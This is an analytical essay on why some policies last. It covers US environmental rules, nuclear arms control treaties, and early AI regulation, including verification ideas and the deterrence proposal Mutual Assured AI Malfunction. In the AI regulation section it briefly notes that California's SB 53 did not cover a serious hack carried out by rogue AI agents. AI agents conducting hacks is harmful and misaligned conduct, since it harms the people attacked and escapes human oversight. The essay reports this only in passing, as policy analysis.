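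Officials had tried limited versions of emissions trading in the 1970s and 1980s, but wider use depended on someone having a problem that trading could solve. Sulfur dioxide from Midwestern power plants was falling as acid rain on northeastern lakes and forests, and George H. W. Bush had promised in his 1988 campaign to deal with it. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) describes how EDF's president, Fred Krupp, joined the White House and an electric company executive, Jim Rogers, in backing a trading system. Krupp had argued that environmentalists should work with markets instead of relying on opposition to industry. The episode largely fits Kingdon's account, in which policy changes when a problem, a ready proposal and a willing government come together.

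Congress included the system in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which passed 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. The cap eventually cut power plants' emissions to about half their 1980 level. Companies received most allowances for free, and those that cut emissions early could sell the allowances they didn't need.

The program beat its targets at a lower cost than expected, partly by luck. Schmalensee and Stavins point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that Congress had deregulated the railroads a decade earlier, for unrelated reasons. Rail freight became cheaper, and many plants could comply by buying low-sulfur coal from the West. The eastern miners who had gained from the scrubber rule lost business. This was a good example of the unexpected cost changes that Yandle had listed in 1983 among the things that can upset an alliance behind a regulation.

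Eric Patashnik counted acid-rain trading among the reforms that last, but the market collapsed a few years after his book came out. George W. Bush's EPA had tried to tighten the system with a new rule, which a court struck down in 2008 because national trading did not guarantee cleaner air for the particular states downwind. Later rules limited trading between states, and the price of a national allowance fell from more than $1,000 a ton in 2005 to almost zero by 2012. Emissions kept falling despite the collapse, under the new rules and as plants moved from coal to gas. Companies that had banked spare allowances lost out, and may have learned not to count on a government's promise that such permits would keep their value.

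### The bargain that failed in the Senate

Environmental groups took acid-rain trading as their model for climate policy. In January 2007 more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of several large environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They spent two years negotiating a blueprint for capping carbon emissions. Republican votes would be essential because Democrats from coal and oil states would resist. USCAP's members assumed that business leaders could persuade Republicans.

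The Waxman-Markey bill, which drew on that blueprint, passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress at town meetings that summer. John McCain, who had sponsored carbon bills himself and promoted the idea in his 2008 presidential campaign, gradually withdrew his support. In the end, no Republican senator would back any version, and Senate leaders gave up on passing a bill in July 2010.

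Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, blames the strategy. Professional environmentalists had treated politics as working out a sensible plan with the affected industries, while the Republican Party was moving away from them. Conservative activists and donors could punish Republicans who made a deal, and energy executives could do little to protect them. She adds that the attempt left its opponents better organized.

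Her main evidence is the contrast with health care reform, which passed during the same recession and under the same president. Foundations on the health care side had also paid for Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations. The coalition raised $47 million over two years, less than the climate side spent on public messaging, and used the money to build networks across the states that could press almost every Democrat in Congress. Its members agreed on detailed principles, including a public insurance plan. When the public plan proved impossible, they dropped it and kept lobbying for the rest.

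The contrast between health reform and carbon limits is informative but imperfect, because health reform was a long-standing Democratic priority that needed no Republican votes, whereas carbon limits divided Democrats by region. In the House, 44 Democrats voted against Waxman-Markey. Skocpol concedes that these divisions and the Senate's 60-vote rule would be enough to explain the defeat. A network of local groups might have persuaded a few coal-state senators, but probably not as many as the bill needed. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argues that without the filibuster, or with a later recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's cleverness.

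Waxman-Markey might not have lasted even if it had passed. Australia's parliament narrowly adopted a carbon price in 2011, and a new government repealed it in 2014, two years after it took effect. Waxman-Markey would have been similarly vulnerable, because USCAP had recruited Baptists and bootleggers but very few voters who would miss the law if it were repealed. An organizer who watched the opposition grow in church basements wrote in Grist's *Harvard professor has it right* that ordinary people could not follow the bill and saw nothing in it for them. The organizer preferred a version that would send the permit money to households.

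### Subsidies instead of limits

Democrats tried a different design in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered tax credits worth several hundred billion dollars over a decade for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories. The strategy deliberately relied on policy feedback. Companies would build and hire, often in Republican districts, and people there would then defend the credits. The Act got no Republican votes in either chamber and needed Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

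The strategy partly worked. Most of the new factory investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal the credits wholesale. But most of the 18 who were still in the House the next year voted for deep cuts. Those cuts were in the budget bill that passed the Senate on another vice president's tie-breaking vote, just after senators had removed the moratorium on state AI laws from it. Credits for buying electric cars ended in September 2025. Wind and solar projects lose their credits unless builders started work by early July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027.

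Credits for nuclear power, battery storage, carbon capture and biofuels largely survived. Electric utilities, oil companies and corn farmers wanted some of these credits and had influence with Republicans. Republicans also liked those technologies better, so this is weaker evidence for Yandle than it looks. The outcome does show that spending money in a legislator's district doesn't reliably protect a policy. Many of the planned factories had not opened, and a legislator who breaks with the party over a factory risks a primary challenge.

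### The finding under the climate rules

Congress never voted for federal limits on greenhouse gases. They began with a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases could count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the EPA could not refuse to regulate them for reasons unrelated to science. In 2009 the agency issued its endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. Limits on vehicle emissions followed directly from that finding, and rules for power plants and oil and gas wells rested on similar ones.

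The endangerment finding looked secure for a long time. An appeals court upheld it unanimously, and the EPA rejected petitions to reconsider it during Trump's first term and again under Biden, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Attacks on EPA's Finding*. In February 2026, the agency rescinded the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls this the largest deregulatory action in American history and puts the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. Rules on traditional pollutants did not change.

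The agency's reasons bear on the case for changing ideas first. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, it argued among other things that the science was too uncertain, citing a report by five scientists the Energy Department had picked. A court later ruled that the group had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's summary, the EPA instead argued in the final version that the Act covers only pollutants with immediate local or regional effects, that American vehicles emit too little to matter, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The scientific consensus was strong enough that the government avoided contradicting it in the final rule, but it did not prevent the repeal.

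In *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, health and environmental groups sued over the repeal, along with 24 states, a dozen or so cities and counties, and a group representing electric-vehicle companies. According to the docket in Martire (2026), 25 other states asked to join the case, mostly to defend the repeal, as did oil, coal and truck-making interests and six state associations of corn growers. In 1998, corn growers had celebrated Earth Day by praising ethanol as a remedy for global warming, because they needed to save a subsidy. By 2026, the climate rules favored electric cars, which don't burn ethanol. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by a regulatory economist who had served in several administrations, observes that the moral arguments that win also vary a great deal with who is in power. An alliance that joins a moral argument to a commercial interest can therefore lose either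 one.

The repeal of the endangerment finding took effect in April 2026, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, and no court had ruled on it by November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). The challengers say the EPA relied on analyses it made after public comments had closed, and environmental and health groups filed a further suit over the procedure in June, according to *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026). In mid-August, Watts Up With That?, a blog that favors the repeal, complained that the court still had no schedule for the main written arguments. Carmakers have no federal greenhouse gas limits to meet in the meantime, so the delay helps the EPA, which acted last.

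Next, on September 14, the EPA repealed the carbon limits it had set for power plants in 2024 and proposed to remove the remaining ones, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*. Health groups, states and cities have sued over that too.

The administration wants a repeal that the next president could not undo. If the Supreme Court agrees that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, no later EPA could regulate them without a new statute. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), suggested that an early win in the appeals court might be the worst outcome for the administration, since it could keep the case from reaching the justices. But a broad victory would make it harder for oil companies to defend themselves against climate lawsuits. In October the Supreme Court heard their argument that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, blocks a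 Colorado county and city from suing them over climate damage. That argument is weaker if the Act does not cover greenhouse gases.

### Broad support, or just low costs?

| Rule | Groundwork | Enacting majority | Who gained from keeping it | What survives in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | About 20 years of smog research and weak laws | One vote against | The public, and carmakers who wanted uniform standards | The statute and its health limits, with exemptions for many coal plants |
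| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years of ozone science | 83–0 in the Senate | Makers of substitutes | The treaty, now covering more chemicals |
| Acid-rain trading, 1990 | Over 20 years of economics | 89–10 and 401–25 | Companies with spare allowances, western coal | The emission cuts, with almost no market |
| Endangerment finding, 2009 | Decades of climate science | None, as an agency issued it | Electric-vehicle companies | Nothing, unless the courts restore it |
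| Inflation Reduction Act credits, 2022 | Decades of climate science | 51–50, with one party | Clean-energy companies and their customers | Credits for nuclear, storage, carbon capture and biofuels |

Support from both parties in Congress distinguishes the rules that survived from those that did not, and so does having companies that gained from the rule and that both parties listened to. Years of groundwork do not explain the difference, since climate policy had at least as much scientific preparation as anything else in the table and has fared worst. The rules that survived are also much older, though, and the risk of repeal falls with age.

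A law can last without support from both parties. The Affordable Care Act passed with no Republican votes and survived the repeal attempt of 2017, when millions of people would have lost their insurance. The Inflation Reduction Act's credits were less than three years old when Congress cut them.

Soot and greenhouse gases make a closer comparison, because the same agency regulated both under the same statute and the same administration tried to undo both sets of rules. The soot limit has survived so far. One difference is that Congress plainly meant the statute to cover soot, while the greenhouse gas rules depended on a reading that the Supreme Court adopted 5–4.

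The rules also differ in cost, which suggests a rival explanation for the whole table. Biden's EPA expected the soot limit to cost about $600 million a year and the vehicle standards tens of billions. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, and cheap rail freight helped power companies cut sulfur. Replacing coal, oil and gas is a far bigger job. Perhaps rules survive when they are cheap to obey, and their low cost also attracts votes from both parties and support from companies. The broad majority would then be a result of the low cost, not the reason the rules survive.

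The Clean Air Act is the main problem for this explanation. In 2011 the EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments alone would cost about $65 billion a year by 2020, though it put the benefits at roughly thirty times that. The tax credits don't fit well either. They required nothing of anyone, and Congress still cut them, although they did cost taxpayers money. Durability can also lower costs. Chemical companies invested in substitutes because they expected the treaty to last, which made the substitutes cheaper.

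For that reason, a fair test would use the costs forecast before a rule passed, not the costs that emerged later. Researchers could list several hundred environmental rules, including forgotten ones, and record each rule's forecast cost and how many votes it got from each party. The informative comparison is between expensive rules that both parties backed and cheap rules that only one backed. If the expensive rules last longer, broad support matters in its own right. If the cheap rules last longer, broad support is probably a by-product of low cost.

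The Inflation Reduction Act's fee on methane leaked by oil and gas companies was close to being a rule that is cheap to comply with but backed by only one party. Many companies could avoid the fee at modest cost because they can sell much of the gas they capture. In early 2025 Congress cancelled the EPA's rule for collecting the fee, and later that year it postponed the fee until 2034. This suggests that broad support protects a rule better than low cost does, but it is only one case, and the fee had never been collected.

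Sudden changes in the cost of complying with a rule would be another test, since they don't change who voted for it. After the oil embargo of 1973, fuel was scarce and the Clean Air Act's car standards looked much more expensive. Congress postponed them the next year but kept the 90% target for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Broad support may have saved the law, while high costs may have delayed compliance.

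## Nuclear arms control: do shared expert ideas hold rivals to a rule?

No court can force a nuclear-armed country to obey a treaty, so an arms control agreement lasts only while each side sees a reason to keep it. Some scholars think experts supplied that reason during the Cold War by convincing both superpowers that they faced the same danger. If so, arms control is one of the best cases for changing ideas first, because even a hostile government had to accept the ideas.

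### A plan that Moscow would not accept

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, with an added rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet and expected to lose most votes at the UN, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

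*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

Having a plan ready for a crisis, as Friedman advised, was not enough here. The bomb had opened a policy window, mainly in Washington, in which officials seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded extreme, and Oppenheimer's group had a detailed plan. But the plan also needed the consent of Stalin, who had ordered a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb. Soviet physicists who agreed with Oppenheimer could not have overruled Stalin.

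### How an American theory became a treaty

In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) argues that a later group of American experts succeeded where Baruch had failed. He calls them an epistemic community and traces their idea from academic seminars to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

The idea developed around 1960, largely at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set it out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They thought the danger of war depended less on how many weapons each side had than on whether either side would gain by firing first.

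Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The victim could still fire back 200, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither has much reason to start a war. Now suppose one country builds a shield that can stop 200 missiles. The shield would be nearly useless against a full attack by 1,000, but it could stop the 200 left after a surprise attack. Its owner might then be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other country, knowing this, might fire before it lost its missiles, or build many more of them. A defensive weapon can therefore make war more likely, and enemies can both gain by agreeing to leave their cities undefended.

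Most senior officers found the new theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces. A rival school of strategists thought that a country could fight and win a nuclear war.

A government still had to adopt the theory. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, had directed the staff of a 1957 study of American defenses, which convinced him that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war. He became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Schelling advised the government, and Halperin later joined the Pentagon. Adler stresses that this community had several factions. Some scientists still hoped for disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while many of the economists had never wanted disarmament. They worked together because they shared opponents, so even this case of idea-shaping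 involved a coalition.

The Americans then had to persuade the Soviets. One channel was the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides since 1957. American scientists argued against missile defenses at the 1964 meetings but did not convince most of their Soviet colleagues. In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who answered that defense was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to protect its population.

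### Would parity and cost have been enough?

Realists, who think countries act mainly according to how power is divided among them, have a simpler explanation. Around 1970 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Neither country could hope to win an arms race, and both could save money by avoiding one. Missile defenses were expensive and unreliable, and an attacker could overwhelm them more cheaply by adding warheads. On this view, the two governments would have signed a similar agreement even if Schelling had never worked on arms control.

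Adler's best reply is that parity can explain why the superpowers reached an agreement but not why it took this form. They could have limited missiles and left defenses alone, as Kosygin's answer implied they should. Instead, they limited defenses with no expiry date and, in an accompanying agreement, froze offensive missiles for five years.

Many of the same experts also wanted to stop the development of missiles that carry several warheads. One such missile can destroy several of the enemy's, which gives an advantage to whichever side fires first. In 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual halt to testing these missiles, but the experts still lost. The United States was ahead in the technology, the military wanted it, and the technology worked. The 1972 agreements did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and the Soviets soon deployed their own multiple-warhead missiles.

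Largely the same experts applied the same theory to both weapons, but the two governments limited only the one that neither could make work. This suggests that the experts helped to choose among agreements both governments could accept, but could not make either government give up something it valued. The Soviets may have signed because they feared an American shield would turn out better than theirs, rather than because Pugwash had persuaded them.

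Missile defense also had opponents who were not experts. When the Army planned sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. President Nixon moved the planned system to remote missile fields in 1969, and a Senate attempt to cancel it failed on a tie vote that August. Without these protests, Nixon might have had less reason to give up the system in negotiations.

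### Fallout and the test ban

Public pressure is a stronger explanation for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. Even people who had no view on military strategy objected to their children absorbing it.

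The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, campaigned to end nuclear testing. In November 1961, tens of thousands of women in dozens of American cities joined a one-day strike for peace. SANE's most effective advertisement, in 1962, showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking down at a small girl, under the words "Dr. Spock is worried." SANE's co-chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, then helped organize the campaign to ratify the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963.

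The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. The United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Once the fallout had gone, most people lost their main reason to care, and SANE shrank. A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has not entered into force.

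That looks like lock-in, although the likely alternative in 1963 was more testing in the air. The treaty also did what the parents wanted. France and China never signed it, but they eventually moved their tests underground too, and nobody has tested a nuclear weapon in the air since 1980.

SANE wanted to end the arms race, while the arms controllers wanted to make it safer. Adler notes that SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers even though its vision of peace was radically different from theirs. The two groups could agree about fallout, and Stix and Maas recommend this kind of bargain to the two camps in AI policy.

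### The Freeze, Reagan and Gorbachev

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed the Nuclear Freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could understand the proposal without learning any theory. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated for it in New York. The House of Representatives passed a version in 1983, but the superpowers never adopted a freeze.

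In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Three scholars give quite different accounts of how protest and expertise led to agreements like this one.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in his three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003) that a worldwide mass protest movement repeatedly pushed reluctant governments toward restraint. Reagan's adviser Robert McFarlane recalled that the White House saw the Freeze campaign as a threat to its weapons program and to Reagan's reelection. In April 1982, as the Freeze was growing, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He had first proposed abolishing intermediate-range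 missiles in November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, where NATO planned to deploy new ones.

Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) makes the narrower claim that protest can help bring the United States to the negotiating table. Protest may threaten a president's popularity, win over members of Congress who can block a weapon, or give officials who already want talks an argument to use against their colleagues. Even after talks begin, a treaty can take years. The talks on long-range missiles that Reagan opened in June 1982 produced none until 1991.

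Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks mainly at Moscow. It credits small international networks of scientists and doctors, who could reach Soviet leaders in private when crowds could not. Outsiders had little access to the Soviet system, but one convinced leader could change policy quickly. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev made limits on Reagan's planned missile shield a condition of any deal. Soviet physicists had told him that the shield would be easy to defeat, and Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist, publicly urged him to drop the condition. Gorbachev did so in February 1987 and signed a treaty with Reagan ten months later.

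These accounts are more compatible than their emphases suggest, since Wittner and Knopf explain mostly why Reagan made offers and Evangelista why Gorbachev accepted one. The main disagreement is over what would have happened without the protests. European protesters failed to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in November 1983, which is a problem for Wittner's account. Reagan's defenders say the deployment gave the Soviets something to bargain for, so a victory for the protesters would have prevented the treaty. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why Reagan had offered to abolish the whole class of missiles. Many people in Washington backed that offer because they thought it would please Europeans and were sure the Soviets would refuse. Protest seems to have produced an insincere proposal, which became a real treaty when a different Soviet leader accepted it.

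### Which treaties lasted

| Treaty | Main route | US Senate vote | End or state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Public pressure, with scientists' support | 80–19 | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A bargain between the superpowers and countries without the bomb | 83–15 | In force, though North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| ABM, 1972 | Expert ideas | 88–2 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
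| INF, 1987 | Public pressure, then experts in Moscow | 93–5 | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| New START, 2010 | Established expert ideas, and concessions to senators | 71–26 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | A coalition of campaigners and countries without the bomb | None | In force, but no nuclear-armed country has joined |

Broad majorities did not protect these agreements the way they seemed to protect environmental statutes. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, but a president ended each of them without a vote in Congress.

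The two older surviving treaties require much less of the nuclear powers. The Partial Test Ban let them keep testing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricts other countries. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have achieved a great deal while requiring little of the nuclear powers. Both treaties also have over a hundred members and can continue if one leaves, whereas a treaty between two countries ends when either leaves. Six treaties are too few to tell whether these two lasted because they required little of the nuclear powers or because they had many members.

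The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, and its end is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Adler's theory. American arms controllers still believed in the theory of stability, and the Russian government, whose predecessor had once needed persuading, objected to the American withdrawal. But George W. Bush had appointed people from the rival tradition, who wanted missile defenses against countries such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

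An epistemic community holds a government to a rule only while that government listens to it. Ozone scientists could point to the hole over Antarctica, which anyone could measure. Nuclear strategists had no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to study, so leaders had to choose between theories that nobody could test.

*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, describes a similar pattern in which networks of scientists helped create promising joint programs, many of which later faltered. Observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

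Good monitoring did not save the treaties either. Detecting a violation only helps if someone can act on it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the inspection systems behind the INF Treaty and New START. Under the INF Treaty, a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked from outside like a permitted one, the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Decades later, the United States discovered that Russia was developing a banned missile. It complained publicly from 2014, Russia denied the charge, and the INF Treaty ended five years later.

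The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was adopted without the support of the countries that have them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition whose unity Segerie admires, helped win 122 votes for the treaty at the UN and received the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty's supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, which is itself a plan for changing beliefs, but after nine years it has not reduced any country's arsenal.

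### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Barack Obama won 13 Republican votes for it in the Senate partly by promising more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits.

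New START expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that this left the two countries' long-range arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in decades, and mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for a year if the United States did the same, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report. It also quotes a Russian diplomat who accuses Washington of preparing to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

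By late September the Kremlin was saying that arms control talks with the US should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Donald Trump had just called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China after a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). China has long resisted such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

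Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and accepted no limits (Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, Reuters reported. The next day, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal (Abdalla (2026), in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*).

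The declaration did reaffirm that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocks this as a vow recycled from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 summit. The belief has at least outlasted the Soviet Union and nearly every treaty that limited the superpowers' arsenals. But a government can sincerely hold it and still build more weapons, since it can say they are there to prevent such a war.

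### What the history is worth for AI

*linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article on the grounds that effective altruists resemble his community of strategists. The comparison is partly apt, since both groups began with a theory about a disaster that had not happened and both sent members into government. But the strategists were also dealing with a Soviet government that could eventually conclude, from the same calculations, that arms control was in its own interest.

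Most of the works Hatz reviews are cautious about copying nuclear institutions. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics answer that inspectors can weigh uranium but not software, that AI changes faster than treaties do, and that private companies lead its development. Governments also have had no event like Hiroshima to give them a common view of the danger. The history of the Baruch Plan is another reason to be wary of any scheme that would make one country's lead permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues think agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be.

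Hatz still finds the analogy useful, mainly because it gives people concepts to argue with and examples of what fails, and makes it acceptable to discuss ambitious plans. That defense is sensible but sets a low standard, since fiction could also widen the range of policies people consider. The nuclear record is more useful than fiction because it shows what governments actually tried. But there was only one nuclear arms race, so nobody can test how it would have gone without Schelling or SANE.

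Baker is more hopeful about checking whether countries comply with limits on training large AI models. Such training needs thousands of specialized chips, housed in large buildings. Inspectors could check mechanisms built into the chips, if engineers can make those mechanisms secure, affordable and unable to reveal private data. Countries might object to disclosing where their data centers are, but the superpowers once told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

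Baker would begin with a limited inspection system that has the authority to grow, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on sites that countries declared, and they missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections, governments gave inspectors wider powers. This is evidence against weak inspections becoming locked in, but looking only at the strongest systems leaves out weak ones that lapsed or never improved. The analogy between chips and uranium is also limited, because chips are not radioactive and so are easier to hide, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training.

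Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, are less hopeful about the tools available for controlling military AI. Physical measurements could settle arguments about the SS-20, but no test can yet show conclusively that an AI system won't behave dangerously. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that countries could start by being more open about their military systems. They also want AI researchers to take a leading part in developing the theory and the methods of inspection, which in effect is a call for a new epistemic community.

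Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses game theory to ask when rivals can restrain themselves, and rates AI as less favorable to restraint than past arms control successes on most of eight dimensions. A computer has checked the theorems, but the ratings are Dasdan's own judgments. Nuclear weapons would also have rated poorly in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to get it.

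The closest thing to a new theory of stability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. In their account, a country would hold back from trying to dominate others with superintelligent AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence was most stable when neither side could destroy the other's weapons. This proposal depends on each side being able to cripple the other's data centers, and on both knowing when a project has gone too far. If they disagree about that, each has a reason to attack early or hide its work.

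## What each route has produced in AI regulation so far

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so AI regulation so far consists mostly of American and European rules. Governments have adopted several since 2023, and some are already weaker or no longer in force. The table applies the three tests of a durable rule to the best-known rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Still on the books? | Enforced? | Doing its job? |
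|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | No, Trump revoked it in January 2025 | – | – |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Never became law | – | – |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | Only in a weaker version | Never in its original form | – |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, with amendments | In part, because the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses | Too early to tell |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | In effect since January 2026 | Did not cover a serious hack by AI agents |
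| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | – |

### An order that one signature could undo

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 owed more to experts than to any alliance of interest groups. That January, government scientists had published guidance on managing AI risks, and over the summer the leading AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House about testing their models. The order made part of this compulsory by requiring any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute the next month.

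The same work had influence abroad. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" the companies' promises.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Congress had never voted on the order, and few voters were likely to notice its revocation.

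The institute outlasted the order, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that its new duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The expertise lasted better than the rule, though partly because it now serves a different purpose.

### California tries twice

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener tried to pass a binding law, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. AI safety groups helped sponsor the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk endorsed it. Much of the tech industry opposed it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight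 of California's members of Congress also opposed it, although they rarely intervene in a state bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), an industry account, says he found it too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also feared that its fixed technical threshold would eventually capture routine development while missing smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

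Newsom then asked a group of AI experts what the state should do. In July 2025, Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to follow their report's advice to "trust, but verify", according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amended bill would require the largest companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September.

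SB 53 therefore needed both routes. Newsom had commissioned the experts' design, so he could hardly call it careless. The fight over SB 1047 had already shown that the legislature would pass something stronger, which gave him a reason to offer an alternative. But the compromise left out safety and liability provisions that lawmakers dropped after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

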